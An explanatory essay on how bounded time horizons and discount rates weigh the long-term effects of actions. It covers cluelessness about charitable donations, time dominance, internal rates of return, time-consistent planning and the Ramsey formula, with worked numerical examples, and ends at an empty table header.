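# Bounded time horizons and discounting in judging an action's long-term impact

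## What do a bounded horizon and a discount rate each measure?

An action can have effects further into the future than anyone can foresee, so anyone who judges it by its results has to decide how to count the late ones. Ethics, economics and planning theory share two standard methods for this. A bounded-horizon criterion counts effects at full weight up to a cut-off and ignores all later ones. A discount function has no cut-off and gives effects less weight the later they occur.

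Suppose a donor gives a few thousand dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets, and the gift saves one child's life this year. Charity evaluators base their rankings on reasonably solid data about the deaths that nets prevent, but their calculation leaves out the gift's later effects. The child may live another sixty years and have children of her own, and as the philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out in *Cluelessness* (2016), a fall in child mortality also changes how many children other parents have. The change in population may last for centuries. More people might speed up economic growth and technical progress, or they might use up resources and unsettle politics. Outside money for clinics might also make a government less inclined to run a decent health service itself.

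### Adding up a stream of effects

To compare the rules exactly, write an option as a stream of effects: v(0) is the value of its effects this year, v(1) the value of its effects next year, and v(t) the value of its effects t years from now. Any of these values can be negative. There are three common ways to turn the stream into a single number:

Full sum = v(0) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) + …

Sum to a cut-off = v(0) + v(1) + v(2) + … + v(T)

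Discounted sum = v(0) + γ·v(1) + γ²·v(2) + γ³·v(3) + …

The full sum gives every year the same weight, however distant. In the sum to a cut-off, T is the last year that counts. In the discounted sum, γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Each year of delay multiplies the weight by γ, so the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year, which is why economists call this geometric discounting. They usually quote a yearly rate r, where γ = 1/(1 + r). At 3 per cent, γ is about 0.97, and the weight falls to 0.74 after ten years, 0.23 after fifty and 0.05 after a hundred. A fifty-year horizon gives those years weights of 1, 1 and 0.

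*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of methods for choosing sequences of actions under uncertainty, explains that planners are wary of using the full sum over an endless future because the total may be unbounded. A stream worth 10 a year and a stream worth 20 a year both add up to infinity. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, they add up to 100 and 200, so they can be compared. This mathematical convenience is no reason to think that later effects matter less, and Boutilier and colleagues advise checking that discounting suits the problem before using it.

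For a choice between two options, only the difference between their streams matters. Adding up that difference from now to a given cut-off gives the cumulative difference, the total by which one option is better than the other so far. Say that giving to charity leaves the world 10 units better off this year than not giving, and 0.1 units worse off in each of the years from 30 to 229. The cumulative difference stands at +10 until year 29, then sinks slowly, reaches zero in year 129 and ends at −10. So the full sum counts against the gift. A cut-off at year 50 gives +7.9, and a 3 per cent discount rate over the whole stream gives about +8.6. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has a stream like this for a real donation, and much of the difficulty comes from that.)

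The cut-off can be either a fixed date or a sliding horizon that always lies the same number of years ahead. Someone who counts effects up to 2100 looks 74 years ahead in 2026 but only ten years ahead in 2090. With a sliding horizon of fifty years, a flood in 2080 has no weight for someone deciding in 2026 and full weight from 2030 onwards, although nothing about the flood has changed. With a fixed end date of 2100, the same flood has full weight throughout, and a flood in 2101 never has any.

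The discount factor is ambiguous too, and its ambiguity is more harmful. It can reduce the value of a later benefit simply because the benefit comes later, or because the benefit may never arrive. The philosopher John Broome's *Discounting the Future* uses "pure discounting" to mean counting wellbeing itself for less because it comes later; the underlying attitude is pure time preference. A hazard rate is the yearly chance of an event, such as extinction or the failure of a project, that ends the effects under consideration. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, the effects have a 37 per cent chance of lasting to year 100, and a benefit worth 10 in that year has an expected worth of 3.7 today, though it is still worth the full 10 if it arrives.

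Both readings produce the same formula. Boutilier and colleagues note that γ can stand for the chance that a process, such as a robot's working life, survives each step. The discounted sum is then the expected undiscounted total over a finite but uncertain horizon. On this reading, a discount rate is a sort of cut-off at an unknown date. Someone who includes the chance of extinction in her probabilities and also discounts for it counts it twice.

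### Expected value and sets of probabilities

The formulas so far assume that the stream of values is known. When it isn't, the usual approach is to replace each value with its expected value, which is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. In *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, Chappell (2023) compares a 10 per cent chance of saving a million lives with the certainty of saving one. The gamble has an expected value of 100,000 lives, even though the sure rescue will turn out better nine times in ten.

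This requires a probability for everything that matters, and nobody has one for the remote effects of a bednet. There are no frequencies or tested models to consult, and a donor who assigns 0.47 to some distant consequence can give little reason for preferring that number to a friend's 0.52. Greaves therefore explores a looser way to represent such a person's beliefs, which Kollin, Clifton and colleagues adopt in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025). They represent beliefs too imprecise for a single number with a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. On one natural view, the set contains every function compatible with the evidence.

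An option is robustly beneficial if it is better than the alternative in expectation on every probability function in the set. (Kollin and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition for "better", which allows ties on some of the functions.) Their worked example, adapted from one by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, compares the bednet charity with a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. The values are stylised:

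| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor grants a wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, so the expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If she buys nets, population may grow, and she cannot narrow the probability of depletion beyond a range from 0.3 to 0.8. On the probability function that puts depletion at 0.3, nets are worth 10 − 30 + 35 = 15, which is more than the wish. On the function that puts it at 0.8, they are worth 10 − 80 + 10 = −60, which is less. Nets become worse than the wish when the probability exceeds 0.36, which is inside her range. Because the functions in her credal set rank the donations differently, neither is robustly beneficial relative to the other. The donor is clueless,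 meaning she cannot say that one option is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other. If she considers only the two children alive today, nets are better on every function, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for the wish.

Under the standard consequentialist rule, a clueless donor may make either donation, since neither is worse than the other. Kollin and colleagues go on to propose an alternative to this rule. Greaves finds the rule too relaxed because it makes the donor's position look like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good options. Someone who knows that two options are equal can pick at random without unease. She also considers a stricter rule that forbids both options, and one on which it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. She thinks the indeterminacy comes closest to explaining the donor's unease, if the unease has a rational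 basis at all. Chappell worries that credal sets may leave us with as much reason to support a charity *for* malaria as one against it, and takes this as a possible sign that the starting assumptions are wrong. The worry is fair, but it does not give us the missing probabilities.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Consequentialism and cluelessness* (Lenman, 2000) turned ignorance of this kind into an influential objection to consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), an ethics course handout, set out the argument in steps. Many important actions, such as killing someone or saving a life, affect who will exist later, and a great many trivial actions do so indirectly. Greaves imagines pausing to help an old woman across the road. The pause delays other travellers by a few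 seconds, and some of them were going to conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the resulting child and her descendants do is then partly an effect of the pause.

The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever know which actions are right. We could not even know that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But we do know that, so consequentialism must be false. Greaves thinks other moral theories face this difficulty too, since any plausible one gives consequences some weight.

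The natural reply is to judge actions by their expected value instead of by what actually happens. Todd (2021) observes in *Cluelessness* that the person you save might be the next Hitler, but might equally be the next Norman Borlaug, the agronomist. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exactly parallel story in which walking past her leads to one. If the two stories are equally probable, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, so the foreseeable effects determine which action is better.

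The unforeseen effects cancel out in expectation, but they almost certainly will not cancel out in fact. Greaves models them as a random walk, a sum of independent steps that are each as likely to go up as down. The expected value of the sum is exactly zero, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps of size 1, the sum is on average about 80 away from zero.

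Lenman had anticipated the reply and objected that it depends on a principle of indifference, by which possibilities get equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. In its general form, that principle leads to contradictions. If all you know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into twenty colours gives it one twentieth. Greaves answers that the contradictions refute only the unrestricted principle. Medical statisticians rely on a version of it whenever they begin from a flat prior, and the two stories about the old woman are exactly parallel, so any unequal split would be arbitrary. This seems right in the old woman's case, although nobody has yet stated the restricted principle precisely.

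She calls it simple cluelessness when the unforeseeable effects are symmetric between the options, as they are here. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one option's long-run effects will tend to be better, other reasons to think that they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The bednets are her main example. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetric, because they involve different mechanisms and different evidence, and no sensible principle requires a probability of one half whenever a debate is unresolved. Some functions in the credal set favour the nets and others count against them, as in the table.

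Philosophers disagree about how much this should trouble anyone. Greaves concedes that choosing a degree course or going to war has the same structure, and that most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Chappell argues that saving a child has a visible value of one life, and that sceptics must show why unknown effects should change that estimate. But the effects of a larger population are partly known, and the donor has definite reasons to expect good effects as well as bad ones. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she allows.

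The dispute affects where altruists should put their effort. Longtermists think the best options are best because of their far-future effects, while neartermists think they are best because of their nearer effects. Many longtermists accept that we are clueless about the long-run effects of bednets, but hold that some actions, especially reducing the risk of human extinction, are robustly beneficial in the long run. Kollin and colleagues lean towards neartermism on the basis of a rule they call bracketing, which is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest.

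### Less important, or less well known?

Discounting or a bounded horizon can settle the donor's choice without giving any evidence about whether the resources will run out. If the donor multiplies the table's columns for future people by any weight below 0.12, the nets are the better choice on every function in the credal set. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the weight falls that low after 44 years. A horizon that ends before the resources might run out also makes the nets the better choice on every function.

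Predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, but this is no reason to give a correctly predicted effect less weight because it comes later. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) drew this distinction in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*. He thought that timing alone has no moral importance. Economists have argued on both sides, and Greaves (2017) surveys their reasons in *Discounting for Public Policy*.

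The two questions also have different answers in practice, because confidence does not decline by a steady percentage each year. At a rate of 5 per cent, an effect next year counts for about 16,500 times as much as the same effect in 200 years, and our predictions are very unlikely to lose reliability at that rate. Some predictions become more reliable over longer periods. For example, a neglected bridge is more likely to have collapsed within a century than within a year. Kollin and colleagues add that a person can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one. Someone assessing a nuclear plant may have no idea whether it will calm or inflame local politics over the next decade, but be quite sure that some of its waste will still be radioactive in 300 years. A fifty-year horizon would include the political effects and leave out the later radioactivity, which is easier to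 predict.

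## When do the two criteria agree, and when do they conflict?

A cut-off removes late effects all at once, while a discount rate shrinks them year by year, but a discounted total is an average of bounded-horizon totals with different cut-offs. We can therefore identify which choices come out the same under every horizon and every rate. Other choices depend on the horizon and the rate in different ways. A sliding horizon also creates a separate problem, because people who use one can keep changing their plans.

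### Discounting as an average over cut-offs

If a stream is worth 5 this year, −4 next year and 10 the year after, and those years have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, its discounted total is 5 − 2.4 + 3 = 5.6. The stream's running totals to cut-offs at years 0, 1 and 2 are 5, 1 and 11. Multiplying these by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and adding the results gives 2 + 0.3 + 3.3, which is also 5.6.

The multipliers are the drops in weight after each year, which are 0.4 (from 1 to 0.6), 0.3 (from 0.6 to 0.3) and 0.3 (from 0.3 to 0). Year 2's value appears only in the last running total, so it counts 0.3 times. Year 1's value appears in the last two, so it counts 0.6 times, and year 0's value appears in all three, so it counts once.

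This works for any discount function that never rises and eventually falls to zero. Let w(t) be the weight on year t, with w(0) = 1, let S(T) be the sum to cut-off T, and let p(T) be the drop in weight after year T:

p(T) = w(T) − w(T+1)

None of these drops is negative, and they add up to 1 because the weight starts at 1 and ends at 0. The weight on year t equals the sum of the drops still to come, p(t) + p(t+1) + p(t+2) + …, and therefore

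w(0)·v(0) + w(1)·v(1) + w(2)·v(2) + … = p(0)·S(0) + p(1)·S(1) + p(2)·S(2) + …

On the right-hand side, v(t) appears in every running total from S(t) onwards, and the multipliers of those totals add up to w(t). If the stream is endless, the running totals must also grow slowly enough for both sums to converge, which they do if the yearly values are bounded and the discounting is geometric. Mathematicians call this rearrangement Abel summation, and *Ranking Investment Projects* (Foster and Mitra, 2003) used it to compare investments without first choosing a discount rate.

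The weights must never rise over time, and they must fall to zero. If someone cared more about 2060 than about 2050, one of the multipliers would be negative and the result would no longer be an average. If the weight levelled off at 0.1 instead of falling to zero, the full sum, which has no cut-off, would have a multiplier of 0.1 in the average.

With geometric discounting, the weight on cut-off T is (1 − γ)γ^T. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a cut-off at year 0 gets 2.9 per cent of the weight, one at year 10 gets 2.2 per cent and one at year 100 gets 0.15 per cent. The average cut-off is 33 years ahead, but about half the weight falls on cut-offs in the first 23 years.

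The formula is simpler in continuous time. At a constant discount rate d, an effect at time t has weight exp(−dt), and the weight on cut-off T is the speed at which this curve falls at T, d·exp(−dT). This is also the probability density of a random end date with constant hazard rate d and mean 1/d. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of ideal decision-making, likewise justifies geometric discounting by a constant chance of survival.

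The averaging result extends this survival reading to every discount function that never rises and falls to zero, since each one is the survival curve of some random end date. But this is only arithmetic, and it does not make the end date real. Someone with pure time preference may be certain that the world will last for a billion years. She will still rank options exactly as if she were unsure when to stop counting. (Whether she has a good moral reason to do so is a matter for the next section.)

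The donation example from the previous section, which used invented numbers, illustrates this average. Its cumulative difference was positive until year 129, and a 3 per cent rate places about 98 per cent of the weight on cut-offs before that year. This is why the discounted sum was positive although the full sum was negative.

### Options that lead at every cut-off

If one option's cumulative difference over another is positive at every cut-off, any average of it is positive too. The option is then better under every discount function that never rises and falls to zero. The converse also holds, because a cut-off is itself such a function, with a weight of 1 up to year T and 0 afterwards. An option that is better under all of these functions must be better at every cut-off. So nobody needs to choose a horizon or a rate when one option leads from the first year and never falls behind. (A tie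 at some cut-offs does no harm, as long as the option leads at others and those have some weight.)

Leading at every cut-off is far less demanding than leading in every period. Foster and Mitra compare a project that returns −2, 2, 3, 4 and 3 over five periods with one that returns −6, 3, 4, 6 and 2. The second project earns more in three of the five periods, but its running totals are −6, −3, 1, 7 and 9, while the first project's are −2, 0, 3, 7 and 10. The first project is therefore ahead or level at every cut-off, so it has the higher discounted total at every positive discount rate.

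Economists call this kind of comparison time dominance, a term that *Time Dominance Efficiency Analysis* (Ekern 1981) helped to establish. *Spaces for agreement* (Dietz and Matei 2015) describes the general method, in which an analyst checks whether an option is better under every discount function in a class, instead of choosing one function. The broadest class it uses contains all functions that fall over time. A narrower class contains only those that also fall by less each year. Narrowing the class makes agreement easier to reach, and each further restriction on the functions requires the analyst to add up the cash flows once more.

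Another pair of projects from Foster and Mitra shows why the extra rounds help. Project A costs $10 million and returns $5 million after one year and $8 million after two. Project B costs $12 million and returns $10 million after one year and $3 million after two. The table gives A's cash flow minus B's at each date, in millions of dollars, followed by the running totals of those differences, the running totals of those totals, and so on.

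| A minus B | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly difference | 2 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Added up once | 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Added up twice | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Added up three times | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Adding up once gives the cumulative difference, and A is $3 million behind at a cut-off in year 1, so A does not win under every discount function. With weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, for example, B is ahead by $0.5 million. Adding up twice still leaves a negative number, and B can win even if the weights flatten out, as it does with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding up a third time leaves no negative numbers, so A is better under every function whose yearly drops shrink, and do so more and more slowly. Geometric discounting has this shape at all positive constant rates, so A beats B at all of them. At 5 per cent, A is worth about $2 million and B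 about $250,000.

A one-year horizon and a constant discount rate therefore disagree about these projects whatever the rate. Requiring a project to lead at every cut-off is stricter than necessary for someone who insists on a constant rate and is unsure only how high it should be. Foster and Mitra report that such strict tests become necessary as well as sufficient when the rate may vary from year to year. The weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, for example, correspond to a rate of zero in the first year and 100 per cent in the second.

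These comparisons assume the streams are known. Dietz and Matei combine time dominance with a similar test for risk. In one of their invented examples, two prospects each have four equally likely cash flows over five periods. For each period, the analyst sorts each prospect's four running totals from worst to best, then compares the prospects rank by rank. One prospect is ahead or level at every rank in every period, so anyone who is impatient and prefers more money to less should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. When Dietz and Matei applied the method to climate policy, no option passed the exact test, and they had to exclude extreme preferences to find broad agreement. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) gives a related test for risky streams, which requires one stream to be better at every constant discount rate and every level of sensitivity to risk.

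Dominance is worth checking first, because the check is easy and can make it unnecessary to agree on a discount rate. But it will not help much with the bednets, because the donor does not know what effects they will have over time.

### Two projects on which the criteria disagree

Consider two more invented projects. Project N yields 10 a year for 10 years and then nothing. Project F yields 1 a year for 1,000 years but causes a loss of 200 in year 150. (F could be a reservoir that supplies water for a millennium and floods a town when its first dam fails.) The totals depend on the cut-off as follows:

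| Cut-off at year | Total for N | Total for F | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | N |
| 120 | 100 | 120 | F |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | N |
| 400 | 100 | 200 | F |
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | F |

Lengthening the horizon changes the ranking three times. N leads at cut-offs before year 100, when F catches up. F then leads until year 150, when the loss puts N ahead again. By year 300, F has made up the loss, and it leads at every later cut-off.

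Now apply a constant discount rate to the whole of both streams, with each year's yield arriving at the end of the year:

| Yearly rate | Average cut-off, years ahead | N | F | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 460 | F |
| 0.3% | 333 | 98 | 189 | F |
| 0.5% | 200 | 97 | 104 | F |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 55 | N |
| 3% | 33 | 85 | 31 | N |

Here F is better at any discount rate below about 0.53 per cent a year, and N is better at any higher rate.

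The averaging result explains why the other two changes disappear. F's first lead covers only the cut-offs between years 100 and 150, which receive at most about 15 per cent of the weight at any constant rate. The lead is also never large, peaking at 49 just before the loss. At a rate of 1 per cent, around 63 per cent of the weight falls on cut-offs before year 100, 14 per cent between 100 and 150, 17 per cent between 150 and 300, and 5 per cent later, so the cut-offs on either side outweigh F's short lead. A discount function that stayed close to 1 for 120 years and then fell steeply could still favour F because of that lead.

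People sometimes convert a discount rate into a horizon by dividing one by the rate, so 0.5 per cent becomes 200 years. This gives the wrong answer for these projects, because a cut-off at year 200 favours N by 100, whereas a rate of 0.5 per cent favours F by about 7. The results differ because discounting in effect averages over many cut-offs. The average cut-off is 200 years ahead, but 22 per cent of the weight falls on cut-offs beyond year 300, where F's lead eventually reaches 700.

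The two criteria also differ in how much they depend on exact dates. Suppose the horizon ends in year 150 and engineers revise their estimate of the dam failure from year 149 to year 151. F's total rises by 200, which moves it from far behind N to well ahead. At a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, the same revision raises F's total by a little under 1. Nobody can predict a dam failure 150 years ahead to within two years, so this sensitivity is a weakness of a sharp cut-off. However, it matters only when a large effect lies close to the cut-off, and an analyst can easily check for it by trying several horizons.

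### How often can the ranking change?

Investment analysts know this problem from the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's discounted total is zero. To compare two options, they can calculate this rate for the stream of differences between them, which gives the rate at which the ranking changes. The internal rate of return of F minus N is 0.53 per cent. If there is just one such rate, a decision-maker only needs to know whether the correct discount rate is higher or lower than this.

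Some streams of costs and benefits break even at more than one discount rate. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open, earns 230 a year later and costs 132 to clean up the year after that. Its discounted total is zero at both 10 per cent and 20 per cent. The mine is worth opening at rates in between, but not at 5 per cent, where the clean-up weighs too heavily, or at 25 per cent, where the earnings are discounted too heavily to cover both costs. Because of late costs like this clean-up, a lower rate is not always better for the future.

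*A Sufficient Condition for a Unique Nonnegative Internal Rate of Return* (Norstrøm, 1972) proves that a large class of projects has only one non-negative internal rate of return, the rate at which the discounted total is zero. A project belongs to this class if the running total of its undiscounted cash flows changes sign once and does not end at zero. Aucamp and Eckardt (1976), in a comment under the same title, point out that the test is appealing because it requires only this simple calculation.

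If the running total is negative at early cut-offs and positive at all later ones, the discounted total can cross zero only once as the discount rate rises. This is because the discounted total is a weighted average of the running totals, and raising the rate reduces the weight on every late cut-off relative to every early one. Once the negative early totals outweigh the positive later ones, they also do so at all higher rates.

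The mine fails the test because its running totals, −100, +130 and −2, change sign twice. F minus N also fails, with three sign changes, yet it has a single internal rate of return, so Norstrøm's condition is sufficient for a single rate but not necessary. Bernhard (1979), in *A More General Sufficient Condition for A Unique Nonnegative Internal Rate*, looked for a test that covers more cases, and noted that standard computer routines already included Norstrøm's. In general, the number of changes by discount rate cannot exceed the number by cut-off, and any difference between them is even. Three changes by cut-off therefore allow either three by rate or one.

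So varying a constant discount rate can never change the ranking more often than moving the cut-off does, and may change it less often. This makes discounting look more stable, but it can miss changes in the lead that matter. N and F exchange the lead three times as the cut-off moves, and someone with a reason to care about the first 120 years in particular would want to know that.

The two criteria agree again at long horizons and low discount rates if, from some date onwards, one option's running total always leads by at least a fixed amount, as F's does soon after year 300. That option then ranks higher under every sufficiently long horizon. It also ranks higher under every sufficiently low rate, because lowering the rate towards zero moves nearly all of the weight to cut-offs after that date. Economists who reject discounting often rank endless streams this way and call it the overtaking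 criterion. It avoids comparing two infinite totals by using only the difference between finite totals at later and later cut-offs.

### Plans that change with the date

So far, we have used each criterion to rank options only once. Many long-term plans take decades to carry out, and the planner has to rely on later people, or on themselves in later years, to do it. A weighting is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start remains best as time passes, provided nothing unexpected happens.

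A sliding horizon fails this test. Suppose the 2080 flood will do damage of 100 to a town, which can build a dyke for 10 in 2026 or for 30 in 2031. With a sliding horizon of fifty years, the council of 2026 ignores the flood and does not build. The council of 2031 counts the flood in full and pays 30 for a dyke that would have cost 10 in 2026. The council of 2026 can foresee this, and because it ignores the flood, it considers the later dyke a waste of 30. It should therefore be willing to pay almost 30 for a law that stops its successors from building the dyke.

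With a fixed end date of 2100, the town builds the dyke for 10 in 2026, and no later council has a reason to regret it. A geometric rate of 3 per cent also works, since the damage counts for about 20 in 2026. A fixed end date of 2075 is equally consistent but not sensible, because the town then never builds the dyke.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) worked out which weightings are time-consistent when the weights can depend on the time of the decision as well as the time of the reward. A weighting is time-consistent in every possible situation if and only if the weights used at any later time are proportional to the original weights for all dates still ahead. This means the ratio between the weights of any two future dates must stay the same.

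This is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of any plans. It is also necessary. Two rewards at different dates can be sized so that they are exactly equal under the original weights. If the ratio of the weights at those dates later changes, one reward becomes the better choice. If that reward were very slightly smaller from the start, the agent would first prefer the other and then change its mind.

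A fixed end date passes because all years before it have equal weight, no matter when the agent decides. Geometric discounting passes because each year always has γ times the weight of the year before. A sliding horizon of fifty years fails because the fiftieth year ahead has full weight today and the year after it has none, but in a year's time the two will have equal weight.

If the weight on a reward depends only on the delay, only geometric discounting is consistent. The economist Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955, and Lattimore and Hutter derive the equivalent result for separate time steps from their theorem. Most people do not seem to discount this way. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days, they take the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110.

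Averaging causes trouble here too. Suppose two people discount at 1 and 5 per cent a year and agree to use the average of their weights. The average weight falls by about 2.9 per cent in the first year, but by only about 1.1 per cent between years 100 and 101, because the more impatient person's weights have almost vanished by then. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) proves that a mixture of different geometric functions always shows this decreasing impatience. It also cites a finding by Jackson and Yariv that a group whose members all discount geometrically, but at different rates, must be collectively biased towards the present. If the pair reapply their average every year, counting that year as the start, they will keep revising their plans.

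The result is different if the two rates are guesses about a single unknown hazard rate. Someone who thinks annual hazards of 1 and 5 per cent are equally likely, and finds the project still running after a century, should be about 98 per cent sure that the hazard is the lower one. If she updates her beliefs this way, she continues along the same declining discount curve, and her plan is consistent because the relative weights of all later years stay as they were at the start. Her plan would be inconsistent if she restarted the curve each year.

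### An agent that always waits

Lattimore and Hutter constructed an example in which a sliding horizon gives the worst possible result. At each step, an agent can either wait or collect a reward, which it can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, always growing but never reaching 1. The agent's horizon is two steps, so it counts rewards at the present step and the next one in full and ignores the rest.

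At the first step, the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits and plans to collect then. At the second step, it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step. The third step, which it ignored before, is now within its horizon, so it waits again. It waits at every step and never receives anything, even though each decision to wait is the best one by the standard that applies at the time.

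Suppose an agent discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9. Judged from the beginning, the reward is worth 0.45 if the agent collects at the first step, 0.54 at the second, about 0.55 at the third and 0.52 at the fourth, so it plans to collect at the third. When that step arrives, collecting 3/4 immediately is still better than waiting one more step for 4/5, which is worth only 0.72 after discounting, so the agent carries out its plan. An agent with a fixed end date would wait until its last step to collect.

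A longer sliding horizon would not help. With fifty steps instead of two, the agent would still wait forever, because the horizon would move forward at every step and the agent would always see a better reward at its edge.

Lattimore and Hutter also examine what an agent should do if it knows that its weights will shift. It can treat its later selves as the other players in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. For the two-step agent, this gives two stable patterns: collect on odd-numbered steps and wait on even-numbered ones, or the reverse. The agent gets 1/2 at once in the first pattern and 2/3 at the second step in the other, both much better than nothing. However, each pattern is stable only if the later selves stick to it, and the theory does not determine which one they will follow. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent weights from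 the start.

The example is deliberately extreme, and not every sliding horizon is dangerous. Programs that play games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a sliding horizon, and Lattimore and Hutter note that these programs seldom seem to suffer from serious inconsistency. This is presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing the longer the player waits to take it. Some real choices are more like the example. A foundation that can always do slightly more good by investing for another year is in much the same position as the two-step agent.

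They also prove that an agent's loss from later changes of plan, judged by its original weights, cannot be much greater than the sum of the shifts in its weights along the way, so small inconsistencies can do only limited damage. It is therefore fairly safe to combine geometric discounting with a distant sliding cut-off, as analysts often do for convenience. At a 3 per cent discount rate, everything after year 200 has only about 0.3 per cent of the total weight. The result gives no such protection to a sliding cut-off at year 20 with no discounting.

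### Is any horizon long enough?

A time-consistent discount rate can still be short-sighted. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) defines the effective horizon of a discount function as the time it takes to use up half of the remaining weight. At 3 per cent a year, this is about 23 years, however much time has passed. Hutter observes that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Five moves, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but certainly not for chess.

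Discounting can also make an investment with a large but distant benefit look not worth making. At a rate of 3 per cent, spending 1 today to gain 1,000 in 250 years is a bad investment, because the gain counts for only 0.6. At 2 per cent, the gain counts for 7 and the investment is a good one, but the same gain in 400 years counts for less than 0.4. Any positive rate rules out even an enormous benefit if it comes late enough, and any cut-off does the same more abruptly. This is the right result for someone who thinks that later benefits matter less, but an unintended side effect for someone who chose the rate to keep the sums finite.

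A horizon that grows with time avoids a permanent limit. If the weight on date k is 1/(k(k+1)), with dates counted from a fixed starting point, the effective horizon at date k is another k steps. Hutter finds this attractive because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and because people seldom plan further ahead than roughly the number of years they have lived. Plans stay consistent because the weights are attached to dates rather than delays. But a society has no obvious date of birth to count from, and the method gives no reason to prefer one starting date over another. Planners in 2026 would have an effective horizon of a century if they counted from 1926, but only one year if they counted from 2025.

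Removing the horizon altogether can also lead to bad decisions. In Hutter's example from 2003, an agent that works for k days in a row earns k² days off, and only the days off have any value. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 days and then rest for 100. One that will live for 10,100 days should work for the first 100. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday should start, so an agent with an endless lifetime never takes a day off. It would do far better by repeatedly working for two days and resting for four.

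The two-step agent also ends up with nothing, but because its horizon keeps moving, whereas Hutter's holiday example has no horizon at all. In both cases, there is always something to gain by waiting a little longer. In *Treating the Future Equally*, the economists Cai and Nitta studied when it is safe to extend an undiscounted plan indefinitely. They took a standard model of economic growth, found the best plan for each finite horizon, and then lengthened the horizon without limit. Under two fairly general conditions, the plans converge to one that is optimal for the infinite future by the overtaking criterion. Hutter's example shows what can happen without such conditions.

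Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon was a minor detail, as long as the horizon was long enough, or a central problem for planning. Projects N and F suggest that the answer depends on the stream. Their ranking is the same for any horizon beyond year 300. But to know that year 300 is far enough, a planner must already know about the loss in year 150 and know that nothing comparable follows it.

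## Are there good reasons to give later effects less weight, or none?

A planner might apply a yearly discount rate for several different reasons. Later people may be richer, so an extra dollar would benefit them less. A later effect may never happen. The planner may think later wellbeing matters less just because it is later, or may be unsure which rate is right and want to average several. These reasons apply to different kinds of effect, and not all of them justify a weight that shrinks to zero.

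### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually write the discount rate as a sum, in a formula that grew out of a 1928 paper on saving by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Someone with twice as much to spend gains half as much wellbeing from an extra dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. δ (delta) is the discount rate on wellbeing itself.

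Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, imagine someone who does not care when she consumes and whose savings always grow. She would keep investing and live in poverty, like the agent in the previous section that always waits. But an extra dollar matters less to her the richer she becomes, so at some point she does better to spend.

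The growth term converts consumption into wellbeing, so it should not be applied to effects already measured as wellbeing. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as people today. With η at 2, an extra $100 would then give a typical person about a fiftieth of the wellbeing it gives now. But a year of severe pain would presumably be as bad for that person as for anyone today. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, therefore keeps the weight on wellbeing separate from the discount factor on consumption, so that the weight can stay at 1 for ever while the discount factor falls.

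The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government. Stern's assumptions imply a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first economic models of the climate, preferred about 5.5 per cent, which was close to the returns investors earned. The last two columns show the present value, at each rate, of a benefit worth 100 that arrives in 100 years.

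| | δ | η | g | r | Benefit in consumption | Benefit in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
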